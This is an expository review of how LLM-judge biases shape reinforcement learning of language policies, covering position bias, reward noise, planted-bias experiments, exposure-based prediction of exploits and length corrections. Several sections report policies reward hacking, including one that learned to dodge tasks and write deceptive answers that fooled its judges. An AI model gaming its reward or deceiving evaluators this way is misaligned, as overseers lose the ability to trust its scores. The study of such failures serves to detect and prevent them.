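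If response A from the earlier example is placed in a random slot, its expected reward is 0.585. Averaging the probabilities from both orders gives the same value, so both methods push the policy in the same direction, but judging both orders is less noisy. If the judge samples its verdicts, one call in each order has about 14% less variance than two calls in random orders. If the judge always picks the more probable winner, one call in each order always gives A half a win, while a single call in a random order gives it a win or a loss with equal probability.

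These are calculations from a simple model. The training studies below did not compare the three arrangements in otherwise identical runs, so they can't show how much a trained policy gains from swapping.

### Order corrections in practice

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) had a PaLM 2 model compare each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the two sets of probabilities. The averages became training labels for a separate reward model, which scored the policy. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same slot in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the first slot and the smallest nearly always the second. The paper also tried taking rewards directly from a language model that graded one response at a time, so response order could not affect the grade.

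Xu, Liu and colleagues address presentation order at several points in Rubric-ARM, which trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. While the judge is in training, the code shows it each pair in random order. When the judge later rewards a policy, it compares each sampled response with a baseline response that the policy generates by always choosing its most likely next token. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and the reward is the fraction of the two verdicts that the sampled response wins (0, 0.5 or 1). When the researchers train a policy with DPO instead, they keep only pairs with the same winner in both orders.

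Across six benchmarks, the finished judge's accuracy varied with presentation order by 1.3 points on average, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. Xu, Liu and colleagues credit the random order used in training. But an earlier rubric-based judge, trained without this reinforcement learning, varied by only 2.5 points, so random order may explain just a small part of the improvement.

The policy results do not isolate the effect of swapping either, because the two judges compared differed in much more than their treatment of order. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score rose from 46.8 to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM's rewards and to 52.3 with RM-R1's.

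*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) corrects position bias while training the judge, before the judge rewards any policy. The judge learns from pairs with a known winner. In each batch, the code counts how often the judge favoured each position, then gives more weight to correct verdicts for the position it favoured less. If the judge favoured the first response in 60 of 100 verdicts, the code multiplies the advantage of a correct verdict for a first response by 40/50, or 0.8, and that for a second response by 60/50, or 1.2.

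Ordinary training on balanced pairs had already brought the judge's average preference close to 50%, and the weighting reduced how much it varied between batches. The weighting changes only the judge's advantages, so the study provides no evidence that a similar weighting would help during policy training.

### What random errors cost

Even when a policy cannot exploit an order preference, the preference still makes some verdicts wrong. If the errors are random, they shrink the gap between the average rewards for correct and incorrect responses, as described earlier. Gupta and Joshi call the remaining gap J:

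J = 1 − FP − FN

Here FP and FN are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Subtracting the group mean leaves a learning signal J times its normal size, which GRPO then rescales by dividing by the standard deviation.

To convert a swap flip rate f into J, suppose that order decides a share f of comparisons, the judge is right about all the others, and the code picks the order at random. The better response then loses half of the comparisons that order decides, so each error rate is f/2 and J is 1 − f. Flip rates of 24% and 53% would give J values of 0.76 and 0.47. This is only an inference, because Zarei and colleagues had no human judgments to check whether the consistent verdicts were right.

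In theory, learning slows in proportion to J and stops when J reaches zero. The experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey agree only in part:

| Policy and task | Random errors | J | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | None | 1 | Accuracy rose from 4.82% to 75.85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Rewards reversed on 40% of questions | 0.2 | Accuracy rose to 72.02% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Rewards reversed at a 30% rate | 0.4 | Training collapsed |
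| Code generation | None | 1 | Score of 20.8 |
| Code generation | Mostly false negatives | 0.3 | Score of 16.0 |
| Code generation | Mostly false positives | 0.3 | Score of 14.6 |

Qwen lost less than four points with only a fifth of the signal left. Llama collapsed with twice as much, although the theory predicts only slower learning. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular model will train safely. The code results also show that two judges with the same J can do different amounts of harm, and that false positives did more harm than false negatives.

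Qwen's tolerance of noisy rewards may be specific to Qwen. In another study in the survey, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the same mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen had already seen many of the benchmark's problems. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

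The harm from errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or individual responses. In one experiment, reversing the rewards within up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the run without noise, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. If the code picks a new presentation order at random for each comparison, the errors probably resemble the individual flips, although averaging over comparisons with several other responses would remove some of the noise.

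Longer training doesn't always make up for the lost signal. In a study with a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, random flips reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The study left out clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the training setup accounts for some of the drop.

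### Errors tied to particular prompts

Errors tied to a prompt repeat whenever that prompt comes up, so sampling more responses does not average them out. In the experiment with wrong answer keys described earlier, a model trained on such errors solved fewer problems, given several attempts at each, than it had before training, possibly because training made the same wrong answers more likely on every attempt.

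Methods that correct the policy's update for known error rates did not help, even when researchers supplied the true rates. These methods assume that errors are random and do not depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi report that only rechecking the answer keys worked.

Wrong rejections can also cluster on certain prompts. One checker in the survey that worked without an answer key rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Researchers measured this outside reinforcement learning. In a training run with the same pattern, the checker would most often withhold reward for correct answers to the hardest problems, where the policy has the most to learn.

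Other errors tied to the prompt do little damage. In one set of short programming problems, faulty tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems barely changed. The inflation did not grow over 800 training steps, which suggests that the policy never learned to exploit the faulty tests.

Shuffling a rubric once for each prompt and reusing that order can accidentally tie the error to the prompt, so the same responses benefit every time the prompt returns. Shuffling again at each call to the judge keeps the error random.

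### When the response changes how much order matters

A policy may still influence how often presentation order determines the verdict. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they cannot tell which response is better, which would explain why the bias is strongest in close comparisons. Order could therefore decide more comparisons for a policy whose responses are close in quality to its rival's.

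That would help a weak response and hurt a strong one. Suppose a response would lose 70% of its comparisons on quality, but resembling its rival makes order decide half of them. If the code picks the order at random or averages both orders, the response wins half of the comparisons that order decides. Its expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.40 with no gain in quality. The result changes if the code counts inconsistent verdicts as losses:

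| Response | Order never decides | Order decides half, inconsistent verdicts count as ties | Order decides half, inconsistent verdicts count as losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would lose 70% on quality | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Would win 70% on quality | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Counting inconsistent verdicts as ties therefore rewards weak responses for being close to the response they are compared with. Counting them as losses penalises closeness for weak and strong responses alike, which could push the policy to exaggerate differences so that the judge cannot miss them. Writing-Zero gives a response +1 if it wins every vote and −1 otherwise, so any inconsistent votes count as a loss, and it leaves open whether a neutral reward of 0 would work better. Dropping the inconsistent pairs, as Rubric-ARM does for DPO, does not directly reward closeness or distance, but it removes many of the close comparisons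 that a good policy could still learn from.

A policy has no access to the response its own is compared with, so it can imitate that response only if it is predictable. Rubric-ARM's baseline is fairly predictable, because it is the policy's own most likely response. A policy whose sampled responses are usually worse than this baseline could increase its reward by making them more like it. This might improve the responses or only make them more uniform, and the Rubric-ARM experiments did not distinguish between the two.

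The available measurements suggest that copying a rival's wording would affect flips only slightly. Zarei and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair of summaries, with 1 as the closest match. The average was 0.876 for pairs that flipped and 0.868 for pairs with a consistent winner. But almost all the pairs were already similar, so the test could not show what happens when a very different response becomes a close copy.

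Similarity mattered more when the judges could declare a tie. For the three judges that regularly did so, average similarity was 0.893 for pairs they called equal in both orders and 0.865 for pairs in which they named a winner in both orders. It might therefore be easier for a policy to earn a tie by resembling the other response than to make the verdict flip when the order is swapped.

A tie option does not reliably remove order effects either. When Zarei and colleagues added one to ordinary comparisons, order-dependent verdicts became more common in six of the eight settings. GPT-5-mini, for example, often named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called a tie, but in the setting with the article above the summaries, its flip rate still rose from 53% to 70% when the option was added.

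The researchers got better results by having the judges compare summaries on one criterion at a time, write an analysis first, and declare a tie if they saw no difference. This cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without the analysis or the tie option. But the judges called a tie in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. These verdicts would make a steadier reward but would often fail to separate the responses in a group.

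Order could also matter more as training proceeds, even if the policy gains nothing from it. As a policy settles on the responses that score best, the quality gaps within each group may shrink, and the judge's position bias would then be able to decide more comparisons. A flip rate measured on the starting policy's responses could therefore understate the noise later in the run.

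## How training finds and amplifies features the policy can produce

A judge's bias towards a feature affects training only when the policy writes a response that contains the feature. The judge then scores that response too high, which raises its advantage relative to the others in its group, and the update makes the feature slightly more likely. The next batch contains more responses with the feature, and the judge scores those too high as well.

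The loop starts slowly because a feature that appears in 1% of responses is present in only about 8% of groups of eight, and the bias has no effect in the other 92%. When the feature appears in 10% of responses, 57% of groups contain it, and at 50% nearly every group has some responses with it and some without. Once almost every response has the feature, every response in most groups receives the bonus, so it cancels out. Growth therefore tends to be slow, then fast, then slow again, and a run can look normal for hundreds of updates before a feature spreads quickly.

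Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how training amplifies a bias toward bold type and lists. They trained reward models, which output a score directly, on preference data from which they had removed both patterns. When they added pairs in which the response with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. They then trained Llama-3-8B policies against reward models biased in this way. One policy learned from a single large batch of its own early responses, while another generated new responses in each of three rounds. After one round, with a third as much data, the second policy was already about as biased as the first, and it became more biased in later rounds.

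Something similar has happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, partly because a reward signal favoured creature words. OpenAI later removed that signal and filtered such words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

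### Planted biases and when training finds them

An ordinary judge has several biases, and nobody knows the true quality of each response, so it is hard to tell which bias a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues built a training environment, CHERRL, to avoid this problem. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B grades each response against a rubric, and a second copy checks for one chosen feature. The training reward is the first copy's grade plus 0.5 if the feature is present. The code records the two parts separately, so the researchers can see the reward rise while the first copy's grade stalls or falls, which is the usual sign of reward hacking.

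They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct and health questions from HealthBench. The four features were particular keywords, a rigid three-part format, a tone marked by blessing phrases, and self-praise. Six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset led to reward hacking, all but the two described earlier.

Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average gap between the training reward and the clean grade passes one threshold and the share of top-scoring responses containing the feature passes another. They calculated this step for twelve pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

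| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, keywords | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, keywords | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

They use the odds ratio to explain differences in discoverability, their term for how soon training finds a bias. The ratio is the odds of seeing the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of seeing it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A response is successful if its clean grade is above 0.5. With an odds ratio of 0.53, if 10% of unsuccessful responses praise themselves, about 5.6% of successful ones do.

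Within each dataset, features with lower odds ratios had later onsets. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature found in good responses spreads along with them, while the clean grade works against a feature found mostly in bad responses. The evidence better supports the second claim. Four of the six odds ratios are close to 1, which means almost no association with success, so the clearest result is that self-praise was held back. The odds ratio also doesn't account for how common a feature is at the start.

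Exploitability is the paper's term for how fast a feature spreads after the onset. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the run involving the format, probably because the model had trouble producing it. When asked for the format, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. Only one hacked run involved the format, so there is little data to support this explanation.

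The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. This is roughly what one would expect when little else separates the scores, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. Larger bonuses did, however, bring onset forward, from step 133 to 91 to 70 for keywords on HealthBench, partly because of how onset is defined. The average reward gap is the bonus times the share of responses with the feature, so a gap of 0.1 requires a third of responses to have the feature when the bonus is 0.3, but only a tenth when it is 1.0.

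Self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered benchmark scores the most. On IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, the VerInstruct policy scored 23.7 after learning self-praise, compared with 33.3 after training on the clean grade alone and 31.7 before training. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 36.1, 47.4 and 42.8. The other features lowered scores by 3.0 to 6.0 points relative to clean training.

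On the Arena-Hard benchmark, however, where an LLM judge compares responses, the self-praising VerInstruct policy scored higher than the cleanly trained one (10.5 versus 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits it learned also raise its scores with this judge.

### Hacking without a planted bias

Policies also exploit rubric judges that have no artificial bonuses like those in CHERRL. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against one judge and evaluated them with three frontier models from different families. They distinguish cases where the training judge credits a criterion the response did not meet from cases where the rubric omits something important. Stronger judges greatly reduced mistaken credit but did not eliminate it, and they did not solve the problem of omissions from the rubric.

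*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a run in which about 90% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a particular medical fact. Training raised the share of these criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The rubric-based judge preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%.

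The rewarded feature here was extra content, which was closely tied to the task because each added statement was another chance to meet a criterion. The policy didn't have to find an unusual behavior by chance, so by Wang and colleagues' reasoning, it should discover such a feature easily. Rewarding extra content is also harder to call a plain judge error, since some of the added statements did satisfy the rubric.

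### Delay, plateau or collapse

Once training finds a feature, the damage depends on what else changes with it. Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into three kinds by comparing each run with one that used a perfect verifier. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but reaches about the same level as in the comparison run. In a plateau, it improves but levels off well below that level, and in a collapse, it falls.

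The table gives the share of decimal sums that two policies solved after training, with a different planted error in each run.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
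| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

With the systematic false negatives, the policy stopped using the rejected format and then learned normally.

The plateaus occurred because responses stopped differing in reward. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned full reward, so whole groups tied and the policy had little to learn from. The policy still kept much of its ability. After the "Certainly" run, Qwen solved 90.0% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with a perfect verifier. The collapsed "python" policy solved 4.0%, down from 86.2% before training.

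The two keywords led to such different results because of the behaviour the policy learned along with each one. It used "certainly" as a cheerful opening to mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output, so every reward for the keyword also strengthened a bad way of doing arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this link between a trigger and real success with a quantity they call conditional advantage:

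C(t) = average of A\*(y) over all responses y that contain t

Here t is the trigger, and A\*(y) is the advantage that response y would have under a perfect verifier. If correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, a phrase found in one correct and two wrong responses has a conditional advantage of −1/3. A positive value means that responses with the phrase are better than average.

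They then ran 51 training runs, each rewarding a different three-word phrase that the starting policy used in 5% to 15% of its responses. Four of these show the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
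| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread and led to a plateau even when they were fairly rare, because they belonged to a correct method. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common but tended to disappear if they were rare. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" repeated its instructions instead of answering. Frequency and conditional advantage therefore both matter, but multiplying them would hide that a phrase with a positive value can still do harm.

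A rewarded phrase can disappear during training, probably because it competes with correct answers that earn the same full reward without it. If correct answers are more common at first, training can strengthen them before the phrase becomes common.

The planted errors based on answer length, which the policy struggled to trigger, mostly caused only a delay.

A verifier with fewer errors can still lead to a worse outcome. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, allowing only those above the right answer or only those below it. The initial false-positive rate fell, but the outcome got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided range taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Errors can also interact. When the verifier both rejected English answers and gave a bonus for "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese, which kept it from finding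 the bonus. Its training was delayed instead of stalling at a plateau, while OLMo collapsed.

Occasional access to a perfect verifier helped more with plateaus than with collapse. Using it for one step in ten turned most plateaus into delays, but the "python" run still collapsed unless the researchers used it every second step. In most cases, nearly every response still contained the rewarded pattern, and accuracy recovered because the policy had learned to combine the pattern with correct reasoning.

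These results all come from one kind of arithmetic problem and from errors that the researchers designed. But the same outcomes appeared with a 32-billion-parameter model and with other variants of GRPO, so they are less likely to be specific to small models or one algorithm.

### Predicting the first exploit

Wang and colleagues' odds ratio needs data from the first steps of a run. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first. Their judges compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some accept responses that contain no mathematics, including stray symbols, unsupported claims to be correct and introductions to reasoning that never follows.

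The prediction rests on exposure, the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Exposure is zero if the policy never produces the pattern or the judge always rejects it.

In one run with N = 256, the policy falsely appealed to authority in 2.13% of its responses, and the judge accepted 61% of those. The policy gave an empty explanation in only 0.59% of responses, but the judge accepted 90% of those.

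- False authority: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 wrongly rewarded responses per step
- Empty explanation: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 per step

The policy exploited false authority first, at step 60. False authority had higher exposure than the empty explanation, although the empty explanation would look like the bigger risk in an audit of the judge alone.

The starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote any of the 14 patterns studied, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. They trained three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. This let them vary how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

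The 36 main training runs used seven judges and included three runs without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted responses containing it rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs.

| Prediction based on | First exploit named correctly, out of 12 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
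| Starting frequency alone | 2 | 0.847 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Lyu and colleagues calculated it on the 24 runs with their four core judges. The first two rows differ only slightly, so the false-positive rate already separates dangerous patterns from harmless ones well. Exposure is much better at predicting which dangerous pattern wins. In 5 of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

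Because the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, the researchers also ran six tests with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted a different first exploit than either the false-positive rate or the frequency did. Exposure predicted the first exploit correctly in all six tests.

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure, as one would expect if a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards before it spreads. For an exposure of 3.3, that means a little after step 80, with a wide margin of error. In all six tests with two patterns, exploitation began earlier than the central estimate but within the predicted range.

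### Why hard prompts matter

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, even though some patterns there had an exposure as high as 9.4.

GRPO's normalisation suggests why. If a judge accepts a share q of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

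Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. Training therefore reinforces an accepted false answer more strongly on problems where few honest answers succeed.

The policy must also do better with the pattern than without it. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time. On problems where it accepts 21% of ordinary responses, the pattern is a good bet. On problems where it accepts 64%, the pattern is slightly worse than an honest attempt, however often the policy produces it. Lyu and colleagues therefore also tested a score based on the difference between a pattern's false-positive rate and the overall acceptance rate, q₀:

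p × (FPR − q₀) / √(q₀(1 − q₀))

This raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by giving lower scores to the patterns that stayed flat on easy problems. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap, but the result matches the arithmetic.

### Blocking one exploit, and later takeovers

After recording their predictions, Lyu and colleagues did four further runs in which a rule rejected one pattern during training, as a developer might after finding a flaw. The policy still exploited something in every run. In two runs, the rule rejected the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. This didn't change which pattern dominated, because the rejected one had not been dominant. In the other two, the rule rejected the dominant pattern, and a different one took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the first exploit in the original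 runs.

Exposure correctly identified the new winning pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did so in none. In the remaining run, exposure pointed to a pattern that never spread. The judge accepted responses with that pattern 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary responses, so the pattern offered almost no advantage.

In six of the main and follow-up runs, a second pattern spread after the first, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate. At the start, a pattern competes mainly with ordinary responses, so being common helps a lot. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, another pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the first. Frequency still matters because the second pattern has to survive until then. In the worked example, the empty explanation had a higher acceptance rate than false authority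 but vanished from the policy's responses before it could take over. In a second run with the same pair of patterns, it survived and overtook false authority.

Exposure is therefore a forecast of the first exploit under a given training setup. *SimHack* (2026) gives another reason not to treat exposure as a fixed property of the starting policy. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses show reward hacking. Onset could come at very different times for the same starting policy under different training recipes, and it was not reliably earlier when the initial rate of hacking was higher. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' results, since their runs shared one recipe and exposure includes the judge's errors as well as the policy's habits. But their timing formula may not hold for another learning rate or algorithm.

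It is also unclear how often a policy would find these patterns without help. None of the three runs without planted patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps, but larger policies or longer runs may behave differently, and may find patterns outside the 14 that the researchers knew to look for.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an unexpected exploit of this kind. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies with each smaller judge for up to 1,200 steps and checked the results with the gold judge.

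The agreement scores below come from a fixed set of responses, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Result of policy training, as scored by the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned without examples | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.94 | High scores |
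| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.34 | High scores |

The 4B judge in the fourth row agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B judge did, yet only training against the 4B judge produced policies that the gold judge scored highly. The two 4B reasoning judges also led to opposite results, though their agreement with the gold judge differed by less than one point. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the hacking, but a KL penalty did not prevent it at any of the four strengths tested.

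The Llama-3.1-8B policy got its misleadingly high scores by learning to avoid the task and write deceptive responses that led the judge to rate this as correct. Its scores from the gold judge rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, which would fit the policy finding this strategy late and training then amplifying it quickly. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy, the judge still failed to detect it.

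This policy also deceived GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second judge from another family would not have exposed the problem here, but reading the responses did. The reasoning judges had presumably learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a higher gold score could reflect either better writing or better deception.

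Training produced a strategy that combined several features, each of which would have looked less dangerous on its own. A list of known biases, or an exposure audit based on such a list, could easily have missed the combination.

### Control as a matter of degree

The earlier table sorts biases by whether a response can affect them at all. In practice, a policy's control over a bias also depends on how often it produces the feature the judge favors, how reliably it can do so, and how much higher the judge scores a response with that feature than an honest attempt.

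The judge's effect on exploitation is easiest to see when the starting policy stays the same. Lyu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as a judge with a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted two of the planted patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

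Training results depend on the policy as well as the judge. With the judge held fixed, changing only the planted doses and the random seed changed which flaw a policy exploited first. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies that started from Qwen models were less successful on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy, even though they trained with the same kind of judge.

Newer judges may be harder to exploit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, still accepted one of Lyu and colleagues' patterns on 84.7% of problems, but the later Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%. With that judge, the policies in their study would produce fewer than 0.2 wrongly rewarded responses per step, about a tenth of the lowest number that led to exploitation in the main runs. A policy that wrote the same patterns ten times as often could still reach that level.

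## Corrections that subtract a feature or tell the judge to ignore it

If a judge overrates a feature, a developer can correct the score afterwards, for example with a length penalty, or change how the judge reaches its verdict, for example by telling it not to favour longer answers. Researchers have tested score corrections on trained policies, but mostly with scalar reward models, which output a number without writing a verdict. They have tested such instructions and similar changes on LLM judges, but mostly on fixed sets of responses.

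### Subtracting the effect of length

A fixed penalty deducts the same amount for every token or character. That amount is hard to choose because judges use different scales. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used eight reward models to rank 184 language models and deducted 0.001 points per character from every score. The penalty brought most of the rankings closer to human preferences, but it had no effect on one reward model's ranking and made another's worse.

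A developer can instead estimate the amount from data. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward's reliance on a set of features as the coefficients of the linear combination that best fits the scores on the audit distribution:

g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

Here φ is the list of feature values for a response, r is its score, and E is the average over the audit distribution. With length as the only feature, measured from its average, g is the covariance of length and score divided by the variance of length, which is the slope of an ordinary regression line. The correction then subtracts the estimated contribution of the chosen feature i:

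r′(x,y) = r(x,y) − g_i φ_i(x,y)

On the audit distribution, the corrected reward has zero reliance on feature i, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. The corrected reward will therefore always pass a test for feature i on the same responses.

The estimate can still be wrong for longer responses. Suppose a developer fits it to two judges' scores for equally good responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens. Judge A's length bonus grows faster as responses get longer, while judge B's stops growing at 300 tokens. The regression slope is 0.04 per 100 tokens for both, so both get the same correction even though their bonuses differ beyond 300 tokens.

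| Response length | A's bonus | A's bonus after correction | B's bonus | B's bonus after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 200 tokens | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 300 tokens | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 600 tokens | 0.36 | +0.12 | 0.12 | −0.12 |

The corrected scores show no linear trend with length up to 300 tokens. But with β = 0.05 in the KL formula, judge A's corrected scores still multiply the odds of a 600-token response over an equally good 300-token one by about 20, down from 220 before the correction. Judge B originally scored the two lengths the same, but its corrected scores divide those odds by 11.

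### Local calibration and linear probes

Local calibration replaces the straight line with a curve. For each response, Huang and colleagues estimate the usual score for responses of about the same length and subtract it from the response's own score. Their main version fits a small regression around each length, giving more weight to nearby points and less to outliers. This would work for both judges in the example if the data included enough 600-token responses.

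The method assumes that the bias changes gradually with length, that the data cover all the relevant lengths, and, most questionably, that long and short responses are equally good on average. If longer responses tend to be better, the curve includes that difference, and subtracting the curve removes credit they deserve. Huang and colleagues therefore let the user choose how much of the estimated effect to subtract.

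On the benchmark RewardBench, calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on average, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty. The average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The researchers also tested the corrected scores in training. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five responses, and the policy learned from the best and worst of them through DPO. These are the results for Llama-3-8B with one of the two reward models:

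| Scores used for training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Fixed penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Local calibration | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's and a statistical adjustment reduces the effect of length. The three kinds of score ranked in the same order by win rate for all four combinations of policy and reward model. Both corrections also reduced the harm DPO did to performance on the other benchmarks.

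This is good evidence that a length correction can improve a policy. It is weaker evidence that the correction lasts, because the reward model scored all the responses before training began, so the policy could not produce new responses and learn from their corrected scores.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct the reward model's internal activations instead of its score. To build a linear probe for length, they average the final-layer activations for verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they then remove from the activations h of any new response:

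h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The dot product p·h measures how far the activations point in the length direction. With α = 1, the correction removes that component completely. The last layer then calculates the reward from h′.

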